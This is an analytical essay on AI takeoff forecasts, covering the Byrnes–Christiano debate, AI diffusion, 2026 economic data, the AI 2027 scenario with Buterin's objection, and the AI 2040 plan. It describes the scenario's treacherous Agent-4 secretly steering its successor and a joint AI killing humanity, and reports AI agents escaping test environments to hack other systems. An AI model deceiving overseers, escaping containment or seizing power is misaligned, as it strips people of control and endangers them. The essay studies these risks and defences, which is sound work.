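Byrnes argues that the distance would be so short because of how a brain-like system would learn. Language models start by imitating what people have written, which quickly makes them useful but helps them less in going beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to learn for itself. It would be unimpressive for a long time, and whatever finally got it to human level should also carry it further. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes little more.

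Christiano's argument suggests that if running faster or making copies gives AI such a large advantage, developers could use these methods before AI reached human level to make up for whatever it still lacked, which would make its rise smoother. Byrnes answers that a smooth rise needs an obstacle that is slow to remove and that keeps a method well short of superintelligence while still letting it do impressive things. He cannot think of such an obstacle for brain-like AI.

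Byrnes also expects the new systems to arrive before anyone has put them to much use. They would need so little compute that their developers would feel little pressure to earn money from them, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the current version than by turning it into a product. Recursive self-improvement might shorten the jump further, but his argument does not depend on it, so his version of the defence would hold even if the critics were wrong about how owners would use an AGI.

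The jump would still not begin in the world of 2026. Byrnes roughly guesses that AGI will arrive in "probably 5–25 years", and he expects better chips and much wider use of language models by then. He also predicted that language models would remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and would not become autonomous researchers. By August 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development under human supervision, which counts against that prediction. If language models found the new method, the jump would begin in a world where many AIs were already doing research.

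Byrnes replies that it would hardly matter who found the method, because the danger comes from what follows it. He argues that even if moderately capable AGIs spread around the world for five years first, a later superintelligence could still overpower or outbid them. This is a different defence of the unchanged-world assumption. The world would have changed, but not in a way that affected the outcome, so a forecaster could safely leave the changes out.

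That works only if each new generation of AI is so far ahead that everything built for the previous one is useless against it. Drexler's prepared world, with verified software and AI-designed defences, is an attempt to describe changes that would still matter. Byrnes thinks such preparations could keep up only if AI advanced much more gradually than he considers plausible.

### Patches, laws and factories

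How much the world changes during a jump depends on which part we look at. Suppose that developers need two weeks to write a patch for a web browser, and users take another four to install it. Suppose also that an emergency law takes two weeks, an ordinary law takes three years, and a chip factory takes four years from the decision to build it to the first chips. These round numbers are realistic. For example, Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, while the European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to law.

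The length of the jump divided by the time a change takes is the number of times people could make that change, one after another, during the jump.

| Change | Time needed | 4-week jump | 1-year jump | 4-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency law | 2 weeks | 2 | 26 | 104 |
| Browser patch | 6 weeks | 0.7 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Ordinary law | 3 years | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Chip factory | 4 years | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 |

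A forecaster can treat a part of the world as fixed if its number in the table is far below 1. In a four-week jump, this is true of ordinary laws and factories, while browser users would still be installing their first patch. In a one-year jump, ordinary laws and factories are still nearly fixed, but browsers have gone through eight rounds of repairs. In a four-year jump, the forecaster can't treat anything in the table as fixed.

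People can respond only after they notice, so secrecy has the same effect as a shorter jump. If the company hid a one-year jump for the first 43 weeks, everyone else would have nine weeks left. That is enough time for one round of browser patches and perhaps an emergency law. The company would know from the start, so it could repair its own network all year.

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the jump. If builders start chip factories at a steady rate and each takes four years to build, a quarter of those under construction will open in any given year. The company's rivals would therefore have more chips after a one-year jump than before it, even if none of them knew about it. The forecaster can assume that slow-moving parts of the world will not respond to the AGI, but still has to include changes that were already under way.

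A forecaster also has to use the same timeline for every part of a scenario. If superintelligence arrives in four weeks, the forecaster can assume that laws stay the same over that period. But if the AI then spends two years manufacturing an army of robots, legislators also have those two years to change the law.

### The argument that diffusion is slow

In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of the economy to change slowly, however quickly AI advances. They think AI affects the world mainly when people use it, and that getting people to use a new technology well takes decades.

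Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the steps in their account. Somebody invents a method, such as a new way to train AI, and companies develop products that use it. People and firms adopt the products, then have to change their procedures, organisations and sometimes laws to get the full benefit. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. In remarks published by O'Reilly, Narayanan says the last step, adaptation, takes longest.

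His example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine. Owners who simply replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the whole building to suit the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that people are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also question headlines about how fast AI is spreading. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5–3.5%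 of working hours.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot on their own phones. Unlike earlier software, a chatbot can fit into existing work with little installation or training. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

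The AI Futures Project also argues that how quickly the whole economy adopts AI matters less than how quickly AI companies, governments and armed forces do. It accepts that industry will be slower, especially where it needs robots or rebuilt factories, but expects capable AI to help overcome those obstacles too.

The two sides also disagree about whether learning has to be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers could not safely let early versions practise on busy roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It thinks self-driving cars took so long because they learned little from each hour of practice, and that this could improve. More efficient learning would help with skills like driving, but researchers running a clinical trial would still have to wait to see how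 patients respond.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to inferring that AI is "normal" because its effects are "gradual". AI could take decades to transform the economy and still be unlike any earlier technology. This objection doesn't help a forecaster estimate how much of the economy will have changed by a given date, because that depends on the speed of the change, not its kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden jump to superintelligence, but they say their argument would apply even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. This helps people who believe in a sudden jump, because a laboratory could then go from AGI to superintelligence while most banks, schools and factories worked much as before. The assumption that the rest of the world stays the same would be nearly right about the economy, even if the jump took a year or two.

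Even if most industries adopt AI slowly, a forecast that holds the rest of the world fixed would be wrong about anyone who adopts it quickly, such as rival laboratories and hackers, who don't have to wait for an industry to reorganise itself. A forecaster who assumes slow adoption must also apply that assumption to the AGI. If banks need ten years to adopt AI defences in a scenario, but an AGI takes over the running of the banks in six months, the forecaster needs to explain the difference. The AGI might move faster if it broke into the banks' systems, which requires nobody's approval, but not if it depended on customers choosing to buy its services.

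### Diffusion in 2026

Software is a good test, because programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what happened next. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool, up to agents that work by themselves, the increases were much smaller at the later stages of production:

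| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had increased overall, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not. Either the additional apps were not very good, or users had not yet found them.

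Like Chen and Stratton, Demirer and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to human work such as code review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. We can apply the formula given earlier for labour and compute to code and human effort, weighting the two equally and holding human effort fixed. Multiplying the code by 2.8 then raises final output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. This is a rough illustration, because real software goes through several stages.

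AI could take over more of that part, as the researchers acknowledge. Their data also exclude most software that companies write only for themselves, the kind that matters inside an AI laboratory. A laboratory that writes a better training program can use it the same day, without needing an app store or customers.

AI's effects on the wider economy were still small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They thought that its effects on employment were small and mixed so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably had older causes.

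Studies disagree about how AI has affected young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not noticeably fallen. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI was at least partly responsible.

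Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how data centre construction had affected the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About 1 percentage point of this went on imports, which do not count towards American output. The spending had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

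These figures measure the building of data centres and the spending of richer shareholders. They leave out any gains from using AI, and Furman calls the signs of those gains "debatable and not large". In July he had told the Chinese outlet Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI, while most had not yet adopted it on a large scale (Feng, 2026, *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?*). He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hoped for. Output per hour would double in 28 years at 2.5% growth and in just over seven at 10%.

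AI companies were changing much faster. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the heaviest users of AI among OpenAI's researchers increased their daily use roughly sevenfold over the summer of 2026. The companies also had models that the public could not use. Patel describes OpenAI publishing hundreds of important mathematical results partly to promote unreleased models. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and METR based its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed partly on models that the public had never seen.

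The outside world was therefore behind both because it waited weeks or months for the newest models and because most firms made little use of models that had been on sale for a year or more. Releasing every model immediately would have ended the wait but done little to increase firms' use of the models.

Both companies publicised how much of their research they had automated, so none of this amounts to a secret jump. Rivals and governments knew that something was happening, even if they did not know the methods. But the defence depends on a laboratory changing quickly while the economy around it does not, and a mild form of this had begun to appear.

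It also raises a problem for Christiano's 2018 prediction. Weaker AI did come first, as he expected, and several companies had it at about the same time, but world output was nowhere near doubling in four years. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slowed development. If that happened, superintelligence would arrive before the economic transformation that was supposed to precede it. The prediction about output could still come true if the economy then took four years to double.

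### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Ege Erdil published very different expectations within two weeks of each other. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

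Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By the autumn of 2026 a model had taken 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Toby Ord had objected that AI was proving theorems without asking deep questions or opening up new fields. Patel thinks this limitation matters much less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mainly wants to know which method trains a better model. It can find out by patiently trying combinations of known ideas.

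Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, doubts that the research loop could produce about ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of compute and real-world data. He told Patel that the evidence for this was too weak, and gave it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. For 2027, he predicted AI that could beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

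The disagreement is more about AI research than about the wider economy. A reader who used AI at work every day told Patel that he saw nothing like the change Patel described. Patel (2026) replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness. He called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. Patel therefore expects AI to transform AI research while it is still of limited help in many other jobs.

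If Patel's earliest date is right, superintelligence would arrive in 2027, when the world would still have nearly all of today's factories and most of today's laws, and many firms would have barely started to use AI. A forecaster could assume these stay the same, but not computer security or the behaviour of rival laboratories, both of which changed within months in 2026. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which leaves 14 years, enough to build three chip factories one after another and pass four ordinary laws in sequence. A forecast that uses his date has to describe the world of 2040, even if the final jump to superintelligence takes only a week.

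## AI 2027 and Vitalik Buterin's objection to it

Five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) as their best guess at how superhuman AI would arrive. They described the years to 2030 in enough detail for a reader to check what they let change and what they kept the same. The title gives the single year they thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

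### What happens in the scenario

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, concentrates on models that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. AI 2027 tracks the speedup with a multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Multiplier on algorithmic progress |
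|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers at 30 times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of AI research, because extra programming helps less and less when other parts of research can't keep up. By September, each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December.

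China steals Agent-2 in February, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with OpenBrain.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor that secretly serves Agent-4's goals. That successor wins the government's trust and fills special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029, America and China agree to replace their AIs with a joint system, Consensus-1, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain goes back to AI whose reasoning people can read, and humans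 stay in control, though a small committee holds most of the power.

### What the authors let change

AI 2027 accepts both parts of the claim about conduct. In its scenario, OpenBrain uses its best models for AI research before anything else and later hands its network security to Agent-4.

In AI 2027, the world outside the company also changes a good deal. China merges its AI laboratories, the market for junior programmers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By August 2027, the Pentagon is planning possible strikes on Chinese data centres.

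The rest of the world hardly changes in AI 2027. OpenBrain's American rivals start three to nine months behind, and in July 2027 they approach the level OpenBrain had reached in January. The slowdown ending merges the leading American projects to give OpenBrain more resources, but the race ending leaves the rivals out. European leaders demand a pause, but this has no effect. Most diseases are curable by the end of 2029, yet a few months later a dozen engineered germs infect almost everyone without being noticed.

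### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin expected slower progress than AI 2027 describes, but in his July 2025 response he accepted its dates and its treacherous AI for the sake of argument. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage.

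Kokotajlo saw no contradiction. He imagined that in 2028 the leading AIs and their companies would buy, partner with or crush their competitors. OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs would then develop almost all the new medicines and machines, and they would not want to protect people from the AIs themselves. This explanation is coherent, but Kokotajlo admitted that it was his private picture of events and that the race ending doesn't really discuss it. Buterin had therefore found a major gap in that ending, because its outcome depends on the leading companies absorbing or defeating every serious competitor.

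The dispute then depends on how far behind the competitors are. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader's and follower's capabilities stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a rival three months behind has 71% of the leader's capability. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, a rival three months behind has only 12.5%.

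Kokotajlo thought that defenders probably could not overcome even a six-month lead. Tom Davidson, who has also written about feedback loops in AI research, answered that a takeover and the defences against it both need physical equipment that takes years to install, so six months should not matter much. The scenario's dates support Davidson's view. Consensus-1 attacks about two and a half years after OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, so a competitor six months behind would have about two years to prepare. The competitor would still have to guess what a cleverer opponent was planning, and it would have to be on humanity's side.

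### Biological attack

Buterin proposes several layers of defence against a pandemic. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps would clean the air. Sensors would detect unfamiliar genetic sequences, and passive tests would tell people within hours that they are infected. Treatments would strengthen the immune system. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission 4-fold, early warning 3-fold and better immunity 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction.

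A person with measles infects about 15 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut would bring this down to 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

The result depends on nearly everyone having the defences. If each measure covered only half of the situations in which people infect one another, cleaner air would cut transmission 1.6-fold, early warning 1.5-fold and better immunity 1.2-fold. Together they would cut it 2.9-fold, and a person with measles would still infect about five others. Viliam, a LessWrong commenter, expected fewer than 1% of people to prepare, and added that an AI could attack in several ways at once or sell filters that stop every virus except its own.

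Kokotajlo conceded that a messy war was more likely than the clean massacre in AI 2027, which kept the story simple to save words. Buterin argues that if an attack might even partly fail, an AI that already holds a powerful position has a reason not to try, so his objection doesn't require humans to win. That seems right for an AI with other ways of getting what it wants. The risk of partial failure would deter Consensus-1 less, because by 2030 it controls the robots, the factories and most of the world's governments.

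### Cyberattack

Buterin thinks cybersecurity will eventually favour defenders, because developers with superhuman bug-finders can remove flaws before they release a program. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey by an AI research tool, but this is thin evidence. He argues more convincingly that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

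The argument shows that somebody could write such code, but not who would have installed it by the time the attack came. In 2026, AI found huge numbers of flaws, as Buterin expected, but people repaired them much more slowly than AI found them.

Kokotajlo accepted that good preparation could prevent a quick defeat but questioned whether that would be enough. He said France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose a war against robot armies from the world's two largest economies. Buterin answered that physical security should stay decentralized, with local police and armed forces using different AI systems. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested the same arrangement inside the American military, but noted that the AIs might all be misaligned and decide to divide the world among themselves.

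### Persuasion

Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and helps them resist manipulation. A superintelligence trying to persuade someone would then face a person advised by an AI almost as clever as itself. He gives the example of a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours. He doubts that everyone could have a good AI adviser in time, but if the important decisions fall within one election cycle, it might be enough to equip politicians, officials and key staff at companies.

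Kokotajlo replied that nobody in the scenario could supply the analyst. Neither OpenBrain nor DeepCent ever learns to make an AI loyal to anyone, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyst anyway.

The analyst would also have less to catch than Buterin assumes. AI 2027 deliberately avoids hypnotic feats of persuasion. Its AI gives officials excellent advice, trades favours and plays down arguments against its interests, and its authors think the story would work even if the AI were only as persuasive as an ordinary lobbyist. A loyal analyst might spot what the advice leaves out. But even without outside manipulation, the officials want to believe that the system is safe, because China is close behind.

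### Whether anyone would build the defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, challenged everyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead by pointing to some chatbot users who had developed delusions in conversation with AI. He asked where the AI was that could talk them out of their delusions, and "Why was it not *already* built, beforehand?" He added that even Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, or to invest heavily in fast defences.

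This is good evidence that useful defences don't appear merely because they are possible, but weaker evidence that people never build them in time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave software maintainers access to Mythos Preview before attackers had anything comparable, so at least one developer has put a defence first. Anthropic already had the model and stood to gain from safer software, whereas nobody had a similar reason to build a tool against chatbot delusions.

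Another commenter, abramdemski, thought Buterin had overlooked that the defences would come from AI. If all the best AIs belonged to one coalition, they could fail to invent the defences that would stop them, or produce poor versions. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain check for this by asking human experts and its AI separately for the 50 most promising defences, and treating it as a warning if the AI missed a very good one.

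Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, and compared the situation to OpenAI's relationship with the public. He wrote that OpenAI could be testing better ways to govern powerful companies, but hardly anyone takes its failure to do so as proof of bad intent. Finnveden objected that if all of OpenBrain's staff wanted the defences, their pressure on the AI would be more like pressure on OpenAI from the government and all of civil society at once. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be different, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and a few worried employees who did not.

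By this stage the two sides agree on more than at the start. Defences could work if several groups had strong AI, at least one of those AIs was trustworthy, and people wanted to use it for protection. AI 2027 assumes that none of these conditions holds in 2028. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story. He predicted that Buterin would find nobody able to build the analysts until 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

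### The policy Buterin draws from it

Buterin supports slowing AI down, preferably with a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he insists that armed forces must not be exempt. He also favours alignment work and transparency rules for laboratories. Kokotajlo agrees that more time would help.

Buterin disagrees with those who want one well-meaning laboratory to win the race. He argues that if defence fails mainly when one group gets far ahead, a dominant laboratory is itself a danger, because nobody could resist its AI if it were misaligned. He therefore thinks hostility to open-weight models is riskier than it looks, though he does not think openness alone justifies speeding up frontier development. Kokotajlo agreed with him about both open models and the danger of a single dominant AI.

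Buterin prefers protections that nobody can turn into weapons, such as clean air and verified software, to global surveillance. He calls this armouring the sheep rather than hunting the wolves. Kokotajlo disagreed, answering that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because nobody could live in body armour. He thinks the most powerful AI at any time has to be trustworthy, whatever protection everyone else has.

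### The scenario and 2026: inside the laboratories

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on quantitative measures, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the first superhuman AI researcher appears in August 2027, 28 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would take 43 months, until November 2028. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research.

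The gap then narrowed. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier speed. Algorithms account for about half of normal progress in *AI 2027*, so by Cotra's arithmetic, doubling the overall speed meant that algorithms improved about three times as fast as before. Agent-2 provides that multiplier in January 2027. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, its multiplier was nearer 2. The last versions of Agent-1 reach that level around the end of 2026, so on this rough comparison Anthropic was close to the scenario's schedule.

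In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has no close American rival, but in 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's best hacking model within months, and Google and Meta were also releasing strong systems. AI Futures Project noticed this difference early. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a variant of the scenario in which two companies trail OpenBrain by only one month.

This is the most important change among the nearly fixed parts, because Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin depends on there being no independent competitor. He had written that he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion itself. He also thought that making an AI trustworthy would probably delay a company by more than three months. So far, the events of 2026 support the idea that several companies can stay that close to the frontier,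 but they leave open how long the delay would be.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders also never stop work before the committee votes on Agent-4, whereas OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in July 2026 and later shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests. These interruptions were short and at one company, but they came at a much earlier stage than the committee's vote.

### The scenario and 2026: governments and the public

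Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems.

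The EU's AI Act was already law when *AI 2027* appeared, so the scenario could have included these powers, but they would probably not have changed the ending. OpenBrain's advantage comes from models it keeps for its own research, in American data centres. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered even the tests that went wrong. OpenBrain could lose money and customers because of a European investigation without Agent-4 slowing down.

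President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press. The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The White House was paying attention about a year before the oversight committee in AI 2027, but its task force had no announced power to halt research, so it would not have been able to overrule OpenBrain.

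The public had also become worried sooner than in the scenario, where the large backlash follows the October 2027 leak. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

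In the scenario, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem after the leak. Fewer people would name AI as the top problem than would say they are concerned about it, so these polls don't show that the real public was more worried than the scenario's public. They do make it less likely that a president could promise to win the race without meeting opposition. The scenario's president meets plenty of opposition and continues anyway, and a real president might do the same.

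### AI 2040

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which it described as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence for ten years when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen among the scenario's six authors.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. It works roughly as follows.

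1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large data centres use. The authors think this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries can monitor.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.
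5. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, under guard, until people can trust a more capable system.

The authors estimate that a cheat who hid the other 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. They also worry that the deal could collapse. By then the world would have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute, and a new race would go even faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants the two sides to be able to destroy the data centres they built under the agreement.

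The plan has much in common with Buterin's. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that laboratories should publish how they train their models and let other companies and countries catch up. He complained that AI companies were automating their own jobs first, when the world would be much better off if they automated them last. In 2025 he had argued that defenders would have neither the time nor the independent AI they needed, and *AI 2040* is an attempt to give them both.

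It also changes far more of the world than *AI 2027* did. The economy grows by about 85% in one year of the early 2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The authors stipulate how one government behaves. Alexander writes that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably.

In both stories, a deal depends on the American president. In *AI 2027*, China offers large concessions for a pause in November 2027, and the president refuses because his side is winning. In *AI 2040*, China again has reason to agree, since an enforced tie is better than losing, and an American president proposes the deal. That premise is reasonable for exploring what a wise policy could achieve, but forecasters also have to estimate how likely it is. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5–20%, and he gives about a 15%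 chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 4–17% chance that the world adopts something like the plan and avoids total catastrophe.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises two political objections. The first is that the plan requires American leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The reader argues that most politicians treat the two as separate subjects and that recent American foreign policy has not followed the rivalry with China very closely. Trump's changing remarks in the autumn of 2026 suggest that leaders can take up the subject quickly, but he still opposed strong regulation, and the plan needs a great deal of it.

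The second objection is that the government might take over the AI companies. It could use laws such as the Defense Production Act, the companies are unpopular, and a candidate who promised a takeover could win more support than rivals with subtler plans. This is a serious omission, especially since officials in *AI 2027* discuss nationalising OpenBrain and the president turns them down. A government that owned the laboratories could sign a treaty more easily, but it would also concentrate power in the way the plan is meant to prevent.

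The authors know that the politics are unfavourable. Axios describes a gridlocked Congress, tension with China and an administration that had only just come round to AI safety. Kokotajlo replied that it was still worth recommending "what would actually be good", even to an audience that would probably not listen. By the end of July he had also changed the order of the steps, telling Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American laboratories would slow them too. This version needs only the US government to act at the start, instead of both governments, but it still relies on the authors' assumption that the US government will use good judgement.
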